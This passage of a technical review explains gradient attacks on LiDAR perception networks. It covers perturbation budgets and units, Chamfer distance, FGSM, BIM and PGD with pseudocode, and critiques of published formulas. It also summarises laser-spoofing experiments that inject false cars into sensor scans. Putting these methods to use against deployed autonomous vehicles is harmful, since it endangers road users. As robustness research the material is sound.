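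Their argument against the sign is geometric. If no component of the gradient is zero, a sign step can move a point in only eight directions, towards the corners of its cube. A gradient of (10, 1, 1) points almost straight along x, but a sign step moves the point equally far along all three axes, about 47 degrees away from the gradient. The per-point variant would follow the gradient exactly.

The whole-cloud variant also follows the gradient, but it can create outliers. If one point has a gradient of length 10 and another a gradient of length 1, the per-point variant moves both by ε, while the whole-cloud variant moves the first ten times as far as the second. On an object with a smooth surface, a few points with very large gradients visibly float off it. Liu and colleagues preferred the two L2 variants for their evaluations because they considered using only the gradient's sign too restrictive.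 In preliminary tests, however, the iterative versions of all three succeeded about equally often.

That similarity is less surprising given that the cube permits movement in every direction. Only the sign operation restricts a step to the corners, and an iterative attack takes many small steps. If the gradient along z keeps changing sign while the gradients along x and y do not, the z movements cancel and the point moves horizontally. The objection therefore applies most strongly to single-step attacks.

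Comparing the raw budgets that Liu and colleagues chose can also be misleading. They used 1 for the whole-cloud variant and 0.05 for the per-point variant, but the per-point budget permits a larger whole-cloud norm, because 1,024 points each moving 0.05 give a norm of 1.6. In single-step attacks on PointNet, the measured norm averaged 1.0 for the whole-cloud variant and 1.2 for the per-point variant. The second average probably fell short of 1.6 because PointNet's max pooling leaves some points with no gradient, so those points don't move.

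### Limits on the number of points

An attacker can also limit how many points move, which corresponds to the L0 "norm", a count of nonzero entries. If more than k points have moved, the attacker keeps the k largest displacements and returns the other points to their original positions. This doesn't limit how far each point moves, so it needs to be combined with one of the other limits.

Liu and colleagues tested this idea with a modified version of the Jacobian-based saliency map attack, an older image attack that changes only the most influential inputs. In each of ten iterations, their version picked the point with the greatest influence on the class scores and changed each of its coordinates by 0.5. It therefore moved at most ten of the 1,024 points, or about 1%, the fewest of any attack in the comparison. Yet its average L2 norm over the whole cloud was 2.6, more than double that of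 any other attack.

The limit can also be derived from the point cloud itself. Liu and colleagues tied each point's displacement to the average distance between a point and its nearest neighbour, so that moved points wouldn't stand out from the surface. They call this clipping, but their formula gives every moved point exactly that displacement, so it also lengthens shorter shifts. This limit suits an object with evenly spread points, but in a LiDAR scan the gaps grow with distance from the sensor. Beams 2 degrees apart are 17 cm apart at 5 m and 1.75 m apart at 50 m. A single average would therefore allow too much movement near the car and restrict it needlessly far away.

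### A budget needs a unit

Many networks rescale their input, so ε = 0.05 may mean 5 cm or something else entirely. If d is the scale that divides the centred coordinates, a budget ε′ in the rescaled cloud corresponds to

$$\epsilon_{\text{metres}} = d\,\epsilon'.$$

For classification, researchers often scale each object to fit inside a sphere of radius 1, so d is the distance from the object's centre to its farthest point. The object classes that Liu and colleagues used include both cars and cups. The table converts the same numbers for a full-size car, a cup and an entire driving scan, assuming a typical size for each.

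| Cloud | Scale d | ε′ = 0.01 in real units | ε′ = 0.05 in real units | A 9 cm shift in rescaled units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cup | 0.06 m | 0.6 mm | 3 mm | 1.5 |
| Car | 2.4 m | 2.4 cm | 12 cm | 0.0375 |
| Driving scan | 50 m | 50 cm | 2.5 m | 0.0018 |

A budget of 0.05 thus allows a fairly small dent in a car, but in a rescaled driving scan it could move a pedestrian's points into the next lane. Anyone who uses a budget from the single-object literature in a LiDAR experiment has to convert it first.

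Whole-cloud budgets must also be adjusted for the number of points. A budget of 1 spread evenly over 1,024 points gives each point 0.031. Giving 120,000 points the same 0.031 each requires a budget of 10.8. Some programs also scale the axes differently, for example dividing x and y by 50 m but z by 3 m. A rescaled budget of 0.001 then allows 5 cm sideways and 3 mm vertically, which flattens the cube into a box and the ball into an ellipsoid.

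The other columns of a scan have their own scales. If the sensor reports intensity from 0 to 1, a shift of 0.09 is 9% of the full range, whereas the same number added to x is 9 cm. An attack that applies one ε to all four columns therefore mixes quantities that aren't comparable. Range images have a similar problem when the network rescales its inputs. If it divides the range channel by 12 m, for example, a budget of 0.01 on that channel is 12 cm.

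In *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of LiDAR Semantic Segmentation in Autonomous Driving*, Mahima, Perera and colleagues (2023) attacked six segmentation networks with per-coordinate budgets from 0.01 to 0.09 but gave no unit, so it is unclear how far a point could move. Their notation for a scan includes the intensity column, so their FGSM equation would change intensity as well, but they describe the attack as a change to coordinates only. For a related attack that injects new points, they give the budget as 0.1% in the text and 0.1 in the results.

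The budgets are most likely in metres, because SemanticKITTI stores coordinates in metres. They would then range from 1 to 9 cm per coordinate, and the largest would let a point move up to 15.6 cm in a straight line. Mahima and colleagues say that their code for PointNet and PointNet++ normalises the coordinates before they enter the network and that this reduces the effect of the shifts. This implies that they added the shifts in metres, before normalising. If they had added 0.09 after dividing by 50 m, points could have moved up to 4.5 m along each axis.

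### Chamfer distance

A budget limits what the attacker may do, but it doesn't say how different the finished scan looks. For this, researchers often report the Chamfer distance. It matches each point of one cloud to the nearest point of the other, whichever point that is, and averages the distances in both directions:

$$D(P,P') = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p\in P}\min_{q\in P'}\lVert p-q\rVert_2 \;+\; \frac{1}{|P'|}\sum_{q\in P'}\min_{p\in P}\lVert q-p\rVert_2 .$$

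Papers use the name "Chamfer distance" for several formulas. *Adversarial Shape Perturbations on 3D Point Clouds* (Liu, Yu and Su, 2019) uses only one direction. *Integrated Simulation Framework for Adversarial Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles* (Anagnostopoulos, Kapsali and colleagues, 2025) uses both directions and squares the distances. The equation that Mahima and colleagues print sums the squared distances without averaging, although they write that they report averages. If 120,000 widely spaced points each move 0.1 m, these versions give 0.1 m, 0.02 m² and 2,400 m² respectively, and the formula above gives 0.2 m. Chamfer distances from different papers can therefore be compared only if the formulas match.

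Chamfer distance can miss large movements because it ignores which point moved where. Suppose a straight row of 1,000 points, spaced 10 cm apart, slides 10 cm along its own length. All but one of the points land exactly where a neighbour used to be, so the Chamfer distance is only 0.0002 m, whereas matching each point to its own original position would give 0.2 m. This may be reasonable for a classifier, since the row keeps its shape. Liu and colleagues count it as an advantage in their paper on shape perturbations, because sliding points along a surface barely changes an object's appearance and ordinary norms don't encourage such shifts. In segmentation, though, each point has its own label. If the row crosses a kerb, the last road point before the kerb may end up on the pavement but still be labelled as road.

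Averaging also hides outliers. One point that moves 10 m adds less than 0.2 mm to the Chamfer distance of a 120,000-point scan. The Hausdorff distance takes the largest nearest-point distance instead of the average, so it would reveal such a point if the point landed in empty space, but it does not show how many others moved.

A larger Chamfer distance does not mean a more damaging attack either. Anagnostopoulos and colleagues compared three ways of altering simulated LiDAR scans to attack the object detector SECOND. The results are for detection, but the point about Chamfer distance also applies to segmentation. The middle column gives the squared, averaged version of the distance, and the last gives the share of mean average precision (the standard detection score) that the detector lost.

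| Change to the scan | Chamfer distance | Detection score lost |
|---|---|---|
| Moving points by up to 10 cm | 0.01533 | 26.8% |
| Removing 1% of the points | 0.07035 | 8.2% |
| Adding 300 points, each shifted by up to 50 cm | 0.00126 | 21.5% |

Removal produced by far the largest Chamfer distance and the least damage. The formula explains much of this. When the attacker only removes points, each surviving point still matches itself exactly, so the whole 0.07035 comes from the missing 1%. Each missing point must contribute about 7 m² on average, which corresponds to a gap of roughly 2.7 m to the nearest surviving point. Because the gaps are squared, such isolated points add a lot to the total, whether or not they mattered for detection. The 300 added points barely change the distance because it is averaged over a full scan.

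### Putting distance into the loss

Instead of only cutting off movements that exceed the budget, an attacker can discourage movement throughout the attack. Mahima and colleagues did this for the iterative attacks in their experiments by subtracting a distance term from the segmentation loss:

$$L = L_{\text{seg}} - \lambda L_{\text{dist}}, \qquad L_{\text{dist}} = \lVert P - P' \rVert_2^2 .$$

The attacker maximises L, and λ sets how heavily distance is penalised. Mahima and colleagues chose λ according to the attack's performance but don't report its value. They also kept the per-coordinate limit. Anagnostopoulos and colleagues combined a similar distance term with a per-point L2 limit when they attacked the detector.

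For one coordinate with displacement δ and segmentation gradient g, the combined gradient is g − 2λδ, so the distance term pulls the point back in proportion to how far it has moved. With λ = 1 and g = 0.02, the distance term cancels the segmentation gradient at a displacement of 1 cm, and a sign-based attack then hovers around that position. With g = 0.5, the segmentation gradient is still larger at 9 cm, and the point travels to the edge of its cube. The term therefore mostly restrains points that have little influence on the loss. At the clean scan δ is zero, so the term contributes nothing to the gradient and can't change the direction of a single-step attack such as FGSM.

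The effect of λ, the weight on the distance term, also depends on units. If a program averages the segmentation loss over 120,000 points but sums the squared distances, the distance term is 120,000 times stronger relative to the loss than if both were summed. Switching from metres to rescaled coordinates also changes the balance. An attack of this kind is hard to reproduce if λ is unreported, even when ε is clear.

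To test whether the extra term helped, Mahima and colleagues divided the Chamfer distance by the drop in mIoU. A lower result means the attack changed the scan less per unit of mIoU lost. They ran PGD with a budget of 0.09 and compared their method with an attack that used only an L2 limit.

| Network | L2 limit only | Per-coordinate limit and distance term | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet | 4.25 | 2.37 | 44% |
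| PointNet++ | 1.97 | 0.78 | 60% |
| MinkUNet | 0.34 | 0.282 | 17% |
| Cylinder3D | 0.274 | 0.255 | 7% |
| PolarNet | 0.483 | 0.414 | 14% |
| SPVCNN | 0.316 | 0.253 | 20% |

Mahima and colleagues' method did better on all six networks, but the comparison changes both the norm and the loss, so it can't show how much the distance term contributed. Running the per-coordinate attack with λ = 0 would have shown this. They also don't say whether the L2 limit of 0.09 applied to each point or to the whole cloud, which would be very different attacks.

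The measure is described as the Chamfer distance per 1% of mIoU lost, which cannot be right for these figures. With shifts of at most 0.09 per coordinate, no point moves more than 0.156 from its original position, so the two averages in the Chamfer distance add up to at most 0.312. At 0.255 per percentage point, Cylinder3D could have lost no more than 1.2 points of mIoU, yet in the main results the same attack at the same budget removed 71% of its mIoU. The numbers make sense if mIoU runs from 0 to 1 and the table gives the distance per whole unit.

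The large values for PointNet and PointNet++, which Mahima and colleagues take as a sign that these networks resist the attack, may partly reflect a low clean mIoU. A network that starts with a low mIoU can lose only a little, so the divisor stays small whatever the attacker does. If one network starts at 0.15 and another at 0.60, and both lose half their mIoU to the same shifts, the first gets a figure four times as high. The measure is therefore more useful for comparing two attacks on one network than for ranking networks.

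### What a LiDAR could actually measure

All these limits treat x, y and z as three numbers that an attacker may change freely. But a rotating LiDAR fires its pulses at predetermined angles, so only the distance can change for a given pulse. A scan of 120,000 points has 360,000 coordinates but only 120,000 measured distances, so an attack that changes coordinates freely can adjust three times as many numbers as the sensor measures.

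Most free shifts thus produce points that the sensor could not have returned. The VLP-16, an early Velodyne sensor, has 16 channels across a vertical field of 30 degrees, according to the specifications that Guesmi and Shafique list. Evenly spaced, the beams are 2 degrees apart, which leaves vertical gaps of about 35 cm at a distance of 10 m. If an attacker raises a point by 5 cm at that distance, it lies between two beams, where the sensor sends no pulse. Sensors with more beams have the same problem, though their gaps are narrower.

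Mahima and colleagues concede that iterative attacks of the kind they ran are "not physically realizable". Sun, Cao and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving*, go further and reject Lp limits for LiDAR altogether. They argue that such limits exist for images because an altered photograph should look unchanged to a person. Nobody looks at a point cloud while the car is driving, so stealth matters little, and hardware restricts the attacker instead.

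Their own limits come from experiments in which they fired a laser at a VLP-16 to create false points. They could reliably produce at most 200 points, within a horizontal angle of 10 degrees, and could place them only to within about 10 cm. When they simulated the attack on recorded scans, they rotated each false point to line up with its nearest laser beam and discarded whatever exceeded the hardware's capability. They aimed to make an object detector report a nonexistent car 5 to 8 m ahead.

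Compared with this, the gradient attacker's powers look strange. The typical segmentation experiment moves nearly every point in a full circle around the car by a few centimetres, whereas the laser attacker can alter less than 0.2% of a 120,000-point scan but can put false points metres away from any real surface. Sun and colleagues could not place a point precisely enough to work within a budget of 1 to 9 cm. Their false cars still succeeded as an attack around 70% of the time after random rescaling had displaced the points by about 10 cm on average. A pattern of calculated 2 cm shifts would have little chance of surviving the same rescaling.

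The argument about human eyes is only partly convincing, because a small budget does more than hide the attack from people. It also keeps the true labels plausible, and the loss and mIoU are meaningless if they aren't. Software can also inspect scans that no person looks at. Sun and colleagues themselves built such a check, which looks for cars that laser beams appear to pass through. An attacker who expects such checks has good reason to keep the geometry close to the original, although an Lp limit only crudely describes what a particular check would accept.

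A bounded attack can be used to test worst-case sensitivity, meaning how wrong the labels can become when each coordinate is wrong by at most ε, without modelling a real attacker. If a network really kept its labels for every shift within that bound, it would also keep them for every physically possible shift within it, whether caused by calibration errors, faulty timing or an attacker.

This defence works in only one direction. Damage from free shifts doesn't prove that possible shifts would do the same damage, since the harmful ones may all be shifts that a LiDAR could never measure. Resistance to centimetre shifts is also almost no evidence of resistance to false cars, which lie far outside any such cube. The test is a reasonable way to compare networks or study how they fail, but it's close to worthless as an estimate of what a person with a laser could do to a car.

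### Range error and shifts along the beam

Sensor error is a more natural standard than human perception for judging how far a point may move. Rotating automotive sensors commonly have range errors of a few centimetres, and a 2 cm error corresponds to a timing error of about 0.13 nanoseconds. Mahima and colleagues do not state the unit of their budgets. If it is metres, the budgets start at about the size of these range errors and end well above it. Anagnostopoulos and colleagues used budgets of 0.5 to 10 cm.

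Even if its budget is no larger than the sensor's error, an attack differs from sensor noise. Range error moves points along the beam, whereas an attack that can move points in any direction also shifts them sideways and vertically. The attacker also coordinates these shifts to raise the loss, which random errors don't do. Sensor noise is also a useful reference for whole-cloud budgets, because small errors add up over many points. If 120,000 points each have an error of 2 cm, the L2 norm of the error over the whole cloud is 6.9 m.

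An attacker can respect the beams by moving each point only towards or away from the sensor, much as Gkillas and colleagues did in their range-image attack. With the sensor at the origin, the beam direction of point i is $u_i = p_i/\lVert p_i\rVert_2$, and the projection becomes

$$\delta_i \leftarrow \min\big(\max(\delta_i\cdot u_i,\,-\epsilon),\,\epsilon\big)\,u_i .$$

The product $\delta_i\cdot u_i$ is the part of the displacement that lies along the beam, and the formula discards the rest. The sensor could therefore have reported each of the resulting points, but the perturbation as a whole still isn't feasible, because an attacker would have to delay or advance 120,000 separate echoes by exact fractions of a nanosecond.

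Restricting movement to the beam direction matters most for ground points. If a sensor is mounted 1.7 m above a flat road, its beam to a road point 20 m away is almost parallel to the road, so moving the point 10 cm along the beam changes its height by less than 1 cm. An attack that can move points in any direction can lift the same point by the full 10 cm, which is enough to make a flat road look like the top of a kerb. Mahima and colleagues found that road, sidewalk and terrain were among the classes most vulnerable to moved points. They allowed shifts in any direction, so some of that vulnerability may come from vertical movements that a real LiDAR would rarely produce.

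## FGSM: one step along the sign of the gradient

The Fast Gradient Sign Method (FGSM) is the simplest gradient attack. It computes the gradient once, on the clean scan, and then moves every point once. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) introduced it for images. FGSM needs one forward and one backward pass through the network, whereas the iterative attacks that Mahima and colleagues ran on LiDAR scans need 40 of each.

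### Deriving the step

Write $g_{ij}$ for the gradient of the loss with respect to coordinate j of point i. For small displacements, the loss changes almost linearly:

$$L(p+\delta) \approx L(p) + \sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j} g_{ij}\,\delta_{ij}, \qquad j \in \{x,y,z\}.$$

The attacker wants the sum to be as large as possible. Under the per-coordinate bound, each $\delta_{ij}$ can take any value from −ε to ε regardless of the others, so the attacker can maximise each term separately. The best choice is +ε where the gradient is positive and −ε where it is negative:

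$$\delta_{ij} = \epsilon\,\operatorname{sign}(g_{ij}), \qquad \text{estimated rise in loss} = \epsilon\sum_{i,j}|g_{ij}|.$$

Goodfellow and colleagues used this result to explain why tiny changes can do so much damage. If n inputs have gradients of average size m, the loss rises by about εmn, which grows with the number of inputs although none of them changes by more than ε. Shifts of ±ε with random signs mostly cancel out, typically changing the loss by only εm√n if all the gradients are equally large. For a scan with 313,000 coordinates, the calculated step therefore changes the loss about 560 times as much as a random one.

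That factor applies to the loss summed over the whole scan. If only 300 coordinates influence a particular point's scores, the advantage for that point is at most a factor of about 17. An image classifier's single label depends on every pixel, so the argument is stronger for image classification than for segmentation.

The formula is exact for logistic regression, because the loss depends on a single score that is linear in the input. Goodfellow and colleagues applied FGSM to a logistic classifier that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s. Changing each pixel by a quarter of its range raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99%. For deep networks, the formula is an approximation.

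Under the per-point L2 bound, the three coordinates of a point share one allowance. Point i contributes the dot product of its gradient and its displacement to the sum:

$$g_i\cdot\delta_i = \lVert g_i\rVert_2\,\lVert\delta_i\rVert_2\cos\theta_i,$$

where $\theta_i$ is the angle between them. This is largest when the point moves the full distance ε straight along its gradient:

$$\delta_i = \epsilon\,\frac{g_i}{\lVert g_i\rVert_2}, \qquad \text{estimated rise in loss} = \epsilon\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lVert g_i\rVert_2 .$$

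*Improved robustness to adversarial examples using Lipschitz regularization of the loss* (Finlay, Oberman and Abbasi, 2018) gives the error of such one-step estimates as order ε². If the loss is smooth, halving the budget ε cuts the error to about a quarter.

The normalised formula would divide by zero at points whose gradient is zero, so the program has to leave those points where they are. The sign step leaves them in place automatically if the sign of zero is zero, as in *Multiple Perturbation Attack* (2022). But Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Attack and Defense on Point Sets*, print a definition in which the sign of zero is +1. Under that convention, every point that max pooling has cut off from the loss would move in the same diagonal direction, with no expected benefit to the attacker.

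### One point, two steps

Suppose that a point has the gradient (0.8, −0.1, 0.02), in units of loss per metre, and that ε is 0.05 m.

| Step | x | y | z | Distance moved | Estimated rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign | 5.0 cm | −5.0 cm | 5.0 cm | 8.7 cm | 0.046 |
| Normalised gradient | 4.96 cm | −0.62 cm | 0.12 cm | 5.0 cm | 0.040 |

The gradient along z is one fortieth of the gradient along x, yet the sign step moves the point 5 cm along each axis. The vertical movement, which would lift a road point 5 cm off the road, accounts for only 0.001 of the 0.046 rise in loss, or about 2%.

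The sign step raises the loss 14% more than the normalised step, but it moves the point 73% farther. A sign step only 5 cm long would raise the loss by 0.027, a third less than the normalised step. *Fast Gradient Non-sign Methods* (2021) explains, for image attacks, that the gain from a step of fixed length depends on the cosine of its angle to the gradient. Here the sign step is 49 degrees from the gradient, so it raises the loss more only because it is longer.

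Weak gradient components also make the sign step unstable. If the gradient along z changed from 0.02 to −0.02, perhaps because a neighbouring point had moved, FGSM would push the point 5 cm down instead of 5 cm up, while the normalised step would change by about 2.5 mm. Zhang and colleagues compared the two rules in iterative attacks on object classifiers and report that the normalised gradient gave stronger attacks and more stable convergence.

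Neither rule moves influential points farther than others. For LiDAR object detection, *Curriculum-Guided Adversarial Learning for Enhanced Robustness in 3D Object Detection* (2025) proposes P-FGSM, a variant that multiplies the sign step by weights that reflect each point's importance and position.

### Curved losses and changed neighbours

FGSM takes a full-length step in the direction given by the slope at the clean scan, so it can overshoot. Suppose that moving one coordinate by δ metres changes the loss by 0.8δ − 20δ². The slope at the start is 0.8, so FGSM moves the coordinate by the full 5 cm. But the loss peaks at 2 cm, 0.008 above its starting value, and by 5 cm it is 0.010 below that value, so the attack has slightly improved the network's predictions.

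A larger budget can therefore make FGSM less damaging. This can't happen with the best possible attack, because a larger budget allows every perturbation that a smaller one does. If a network's accuracy recovers as ε grows, the attack is probably failing, and the network may not be any more robust.

How close the loss is to linear depends partly on how the network was trained. *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization* (2019) measured how far the loss departed from its linear estimate in image classifiers trained on attacked images. The departure was around 10 when the training attacks had one or two steps and around 0.1 when they had four or more. *Make Some Noise* (2022) describes a related failure after single-step training, in which peaks in the loss very close to the clean image misdirect FGSM. The LiDAR networks that Mahima and colleagues attacked were mostly standard published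 models, so these numbers are weak evidence about them. Comparing one-step and multi-step attacks is still a useful check on LiDAR networks. As *Batch-in-Batch* (2024) points out, the two should succeed about equally often if the loss is close to linear, so a large gap between their success rates is a sign of curvature.

Many networks are piecewise linear, meaning their scores change at a constant rate within each small region of input space and at a different rate in the next. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that, in image networks, the FGSM direction crosses more of these regions than a random direction does, and concluded that Goodfellow and colleagues were wrong to treat the network as linear around the input. FGSM can still work because neighbouring regions may have similar rates, but the gradient at the starting point becomes less reliable as the step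 gets longer.

Point clouds add abrupt changes to this curvature when points cross into other cells or groups. With 10 cm voxels, a shift of 5 cm in every coordinate moves 88% of randomly placed points into a different cell, so most of the cell assignments used to compute the FGSM gradient no longer hold after the step. If the attacker instead takes ten steps of 0.5 cm, only 14% of the points change cell before the attacker computes the next gradient.

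Smaller steps may not solve the problem entirely. *AdvPC* (2019) found that DGCNN, an object classifier that recomputes each point's neighbours at every layer, was generally the most robust of the networks it attacked. The paper suggests that the gradient's direction may change sharply between iterations because the neighbourhoods change. This would hinder iterative attacks too, but the explanation is untested.

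### One step against ten

Liu and colleagues compared one-step and iterative attacks on their 1,024-point clouds of single objects from ModelNet40, a collection of computer models in 40 classes. They attacked only the clouds that the network had classified correctly, around 90% of the total. The budgets were again 1 for the whole-cloud attack and 0.05 for the per-point attack, and the iterative attacks ran for ten iterations. The table gives the share of attacked clouds that the network then misclassified.

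| Network | Attack | One step | Ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet | Whole-cloud L2 | 58.8% | 90.1% |
| PointNet | Per-point L2 | 40.0% | 88.1% |
| PointNet++ | Whole-cloud L2 | 36.5% | 96.4% |
| PointNet++ | Per-point L2 | 31.0% | 96.6% |

PointNet++ looks more robust than PointNet against a one-step attack, but less robust against a ten-step attack. The same reversal appears on a subset of 16 easily distinguished classes, where the whole-cloud attack succeeded on 39.8% of clouds for PointNet and 36.1% for PointNet++ with one step, but on 74.2% and 92.2% with ten. A single-step test can therefore rank networks in the wrong order. PointNet++ groups neighbouring points and PointNet doesn't, so regrouping may be why one step does so poorly against PointNet++. But the networks also differ in other ways, and Liu and colleagues didn't isolate this cause.

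The iterative attacks also moved the points less. On PointNet with the 16-class subset, going from one step to ten reduced the average whole-cloud norm from 1.0 to 0.6, and the norm in the per-point attack from 1.2 to 0.7. This is expected if the loss is curved, because the gradient changes direction along the way and some of the early movement proves useless. With a linear loss, ten steps of the same total length would follow a straight line and end just as far from the start. The step length is uncertain, however. The printed formula for the iterative attack uses the full ε in each of the ten steps, which is hard to reconcile with such small final norms, so the code probably used shorter steps.

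With a single step, the whole-cloud attack did better than the per-point attack on both networks, probably because it moves the most influential points farthest. After ten steps the two attacks performed almost equally well, which suggests that repeated correction matters more than the choice between these two rules.

These results date from 2019 and concern classifiers, where an attack succeeds as soon as one label changes, so we can't use them to predict how much mIoU a LiDAR segmentation network would lose. The one-step attacks in the table also don't use the sign of the gradient, so strictly they are related to FGSM rather than examples of it. The results are still strong evidence against relying on a single step to judge robustness. In their later work on shape perturbations, Liu and colleagues used 100 iterations and a budget of 2 for the whole-cloud attack. *LiDAR-SHIELD* (2026), a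 framework for testing the robustness of LiDAR segmentation, uses 40-step PGD as its white-box attack.

### FGSM with only non-negative shifts

Mahima and colleagues included FGSM in their tests of six LiDAR segmentation networks, but they altered it. In preliminary tests its perturbations were too conspicuous, which they attributed to the absence of the distance term that restrained their iterative attacks. They responded by limiting the perturbation to non-negative values. The equation they print is still the standard one, and the change appears only in the text. Read literally, it means

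$$\delta_{ij} = \max\big(\epsilon\,\operatorname{sign}(g_{ij}),\,0\big).$$

Each coordinate can now only increase by ε or stay the same. In KITTI's coordinate system, x points forward, y left and z up, so points can move forward, left and up in any combination, but never backward, right or down.

For the point with gradient (0.8, −0.1, 0.02), the modified step is (5, 0, 5) cm, and the estimated rise in loss falls only slightly, from 0.046 to 0.041. If every component of the gradient had the opposite sign, the standard step would still raise the loss by an estimated 0.046, but the modified step could move the point only along y and would raise it by 0.005. The strength of the modified attack therefore depends on which way the axes point. If positive and negative gradients are equally common and equally large, the restriction halves the estimated rise in loss.

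The modified step can also be written in another form. For every coordinate with a nonzero gradient,

$$\max\big(\epsilon\,\operatorname{sign}(g_{ij}),\,0\big) = \frac{\epsilon}{2} + \frac{\epsilon}{2}\operatorname{sign}(g_{ij}).$$

This is standard FGSM with half the budget, plus a shift of the whole scan by ε/2 along each axis. At Mahima and colleagues' largest budget, 0.09, the attack is FGSM at 0.045 on a scan displaced by 0.045 forward, left and up. A network that subtracts the mean of the coordinates removes the displacement, leaving only FGSM at half the budget. In a voxel-based network, the displacement may also do some damage by pushing points into other cells, but the attacker didn't choose it for that purpose.

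The restriction makes the perturbation less conspicuous on average, because it halves the mean squared displacement when both signs are equally common. Reducing ε by 29% would also have halved it, while keeping every direction available and preserving 71% of the estimated rise in loss instead of 50%. The smaller ε would also have shortened the largest individual movements, which the restriction leaves unchanged.

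The published FGSM figures therefore don't measure the standard method at the stated budgets, and probably understate the damage it can do. Mahima and colleagues found that FGSM did less harm than PGD and MI-FGSM, which is plausible given the results on single objects. But their iterative attacks could also move points in every direction and used a distance term, so we can't attribute the whole gap to the extra steps.

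The restriction may also have affected the comparison between networks. PointNet and PointNet++, whose code normalises the coordinates, were especially resistant to FGSM. If that code subtracts the mean, it would have cancelled the common displacement, so these two networks would have faced a weaker attack than the other four. Rerunning FGSM without the restriction would test this and take little compute, since each scan needs only one gradient.

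## BIM and PGD: repeated steps, clipping and the random start

FGSM computes one gradient, at the clean scan, and uses it for the entire movement. An attacker can also move the points a short distance, compute a new gradient at their new positions, and repeat. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio did this for photographs in *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016) and called it the basic iterative method (BIM). Mądry, Makelov and colleagues described the same iteration in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) as projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard technique for optimising under a constraint, and started it from random points near each image. The method is called "descent" even though the attacker wants to raise the loss, because raising the loss is the same as descending its negative.

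### Both algorithms, line by line

Let P be the N × 3 array of measured coordinates and δ an array of the same shape that holds the displacements. The intensities r and the labels y stay fixed. The attacker chooses the budget ε, the step size α and the number of steps T. Under the per-coordinate bound, the algorithms are:

```
1   δ = zeros(N, 3)                        (BIM)
    δ = uniform(-ε, ε, size = (N, 3))      (PGD)
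2   repeat T times:
3       G = gradient of L(f(P + δ, r), y) with respect to δ
4       δ = δ + α · sign(G)
5       δ = clip(δ, -ε, ε)
6   return P + δ
```

In line 1, BIM leaves every point where the sensor measured it, while PGD shifts each coordinate by its own random amount. Each shift has a mean square of ε²/3, so the three together displace a point by a root-mean-square distance of ε. With a budget of 5 cm, a typical point starts about 5 cm from its measured position.

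Line 3 needs a forward and a backward pass. The forward pass should include the preprocessing, so that the moved points are sorted into new cells or neighbour lists before each gradient is computed. An attacker who uses the network's predictions instead of the true labels has to record them on the clean scan before line 1, because a random start may change some of them.

Line 4 moves every coordinate with a nonzero gradient by exactly α. For a targeted attack, y holds the labels that the attacker wants, and the plus sign becomes a minus. Line 5 limits the total displacement from the measured position, so if a point starts at x = 12.40 m and ε is 5 cm, x stays between 12.35 and 12.45 m however many steps follow. Kurakin and colleagues' clip also keeps pixel values between 0 and 255, but coordinates have no such natural range, so the point cloud version can omit that limit.

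Some published formulas contain errors that would break or weaken an attack if copied into code. *Feature Squeezing* (2017) describes BIM correctly in words, but its formula clips the step instead of the result. With a step of 1 cm and an allowed interval from 12.35 to 12.45 m, the formula would clip 0.01 to 12.35 and add that to the old coordinate, which puts the point at 24.75 m. Mądry and colleagues print an update that evaluates the gradient at the clean input x in every step. Code that followed it literally would use the same gradient signs each time, and from a clean start it would reproduce FGSM whenever the steps add up to at least ε. *Torchattacks* (2020), the paper for a library of attack code, prints the gradient at the current point, as in line 3.

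### Clipping and projection

Under the per-coordinate bound, clipping each coordinate is the same operation as projecting the result back into the budget, so this step does not distinguish PGD from BIM. *Closeness and Uncertainty Aware Adversarial Examples Detection in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020) nevertheless states that PGD differs from BIM because it projects "instead of clipping", and *Exploiting epistemic uncertainty of the deep learning models to generate adversarial samples* (2021) repeats the claim.

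The random start is therefore the only difference, as Mahima and colleagues state. The survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) also reports that BIM is equivalent to the per-coordinate version of PGD.

Under an L2 bound, lines 4 and 5 both change. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022) gives a general form,

$$\delta \leftarrow \Pi_\epsilon\big(\delta + \alpha\,\mu(G)\big),$$

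where μ(G) is the steepest direction of unit length in the chosen norm and $\Pi_\epsilon$ is the projection. For the per-coordinate bound, μ is the sign. For the L2 bounds, μ divides the gradient of the whole cloud, or of each point, by its length.

The step and the projection should use the same norm. Zhang, Hou and Yuan (2022), in *A Comprehensive Study of the Robustness for LiDAR-based 3D Object Detectors*, limit each point's displacement separately, but the step formula they print divides the gradient by a norm that appears to cover the whole cloud. All the points would then share one step of length α. If 120,000 points had equally long gradients and α were 1 cm, each point would move 0.03 mm per step and 1.2 mm in 40 steps, far less than the 10 cm budget in one of their examples. The formula may be shorthand for dividing each point's gradient by its own length, which would avoid the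 problem.

The random start also needs adjusting for a per-point L2 budget. If the attacker draws the x, y and z offsets independently and uniformly from −ε to ε, about 48% of the points start outside their budget, because a ball fills about 52% of the cube around it. Projecting those points onto the ball puts them all on its surface. To spread the starting points evenly through the ball, the attacker can choose a random direction and a distance of $\epsilon u^{1/3}$, with u drawn uniformly from 0 to 1.

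### Attacks that share a name

*LiDAR-SHIELD* uses the name PGD for two different procedures. Its attack on object detectors shifts the points themselves and starts at random positions. Its attack on segmentation networks changes the range image and starts from the clean one, so Kurakin and colleagues would have called it BIM. Calling it PGD still has some historical support, because Mądry and colleagues apply the term to repeated FGSM in general. Their formula doesn't include the random start, which appears only in the description of their experiments.

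The attack library Torchattacks lets the user switch off PGD's random start, and, according to *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016), so does CleverHans. If a paper's only description of its attack is "PGD" from one of these libraries, the attack could have been either BIM or PGD.

The 2021 paper on attacking indoor point clouds mentions a random initialisation in its text, but its printed algorithm starts from the clean cloud, so it is unclear which the attack used. The algorithm also clips the coordinates themselves to between −ε and ε, which would force every point in the room into a cube 2ε wide. In the text, the clipping applies to the changes in the coordinates, and the code presumably did the same.

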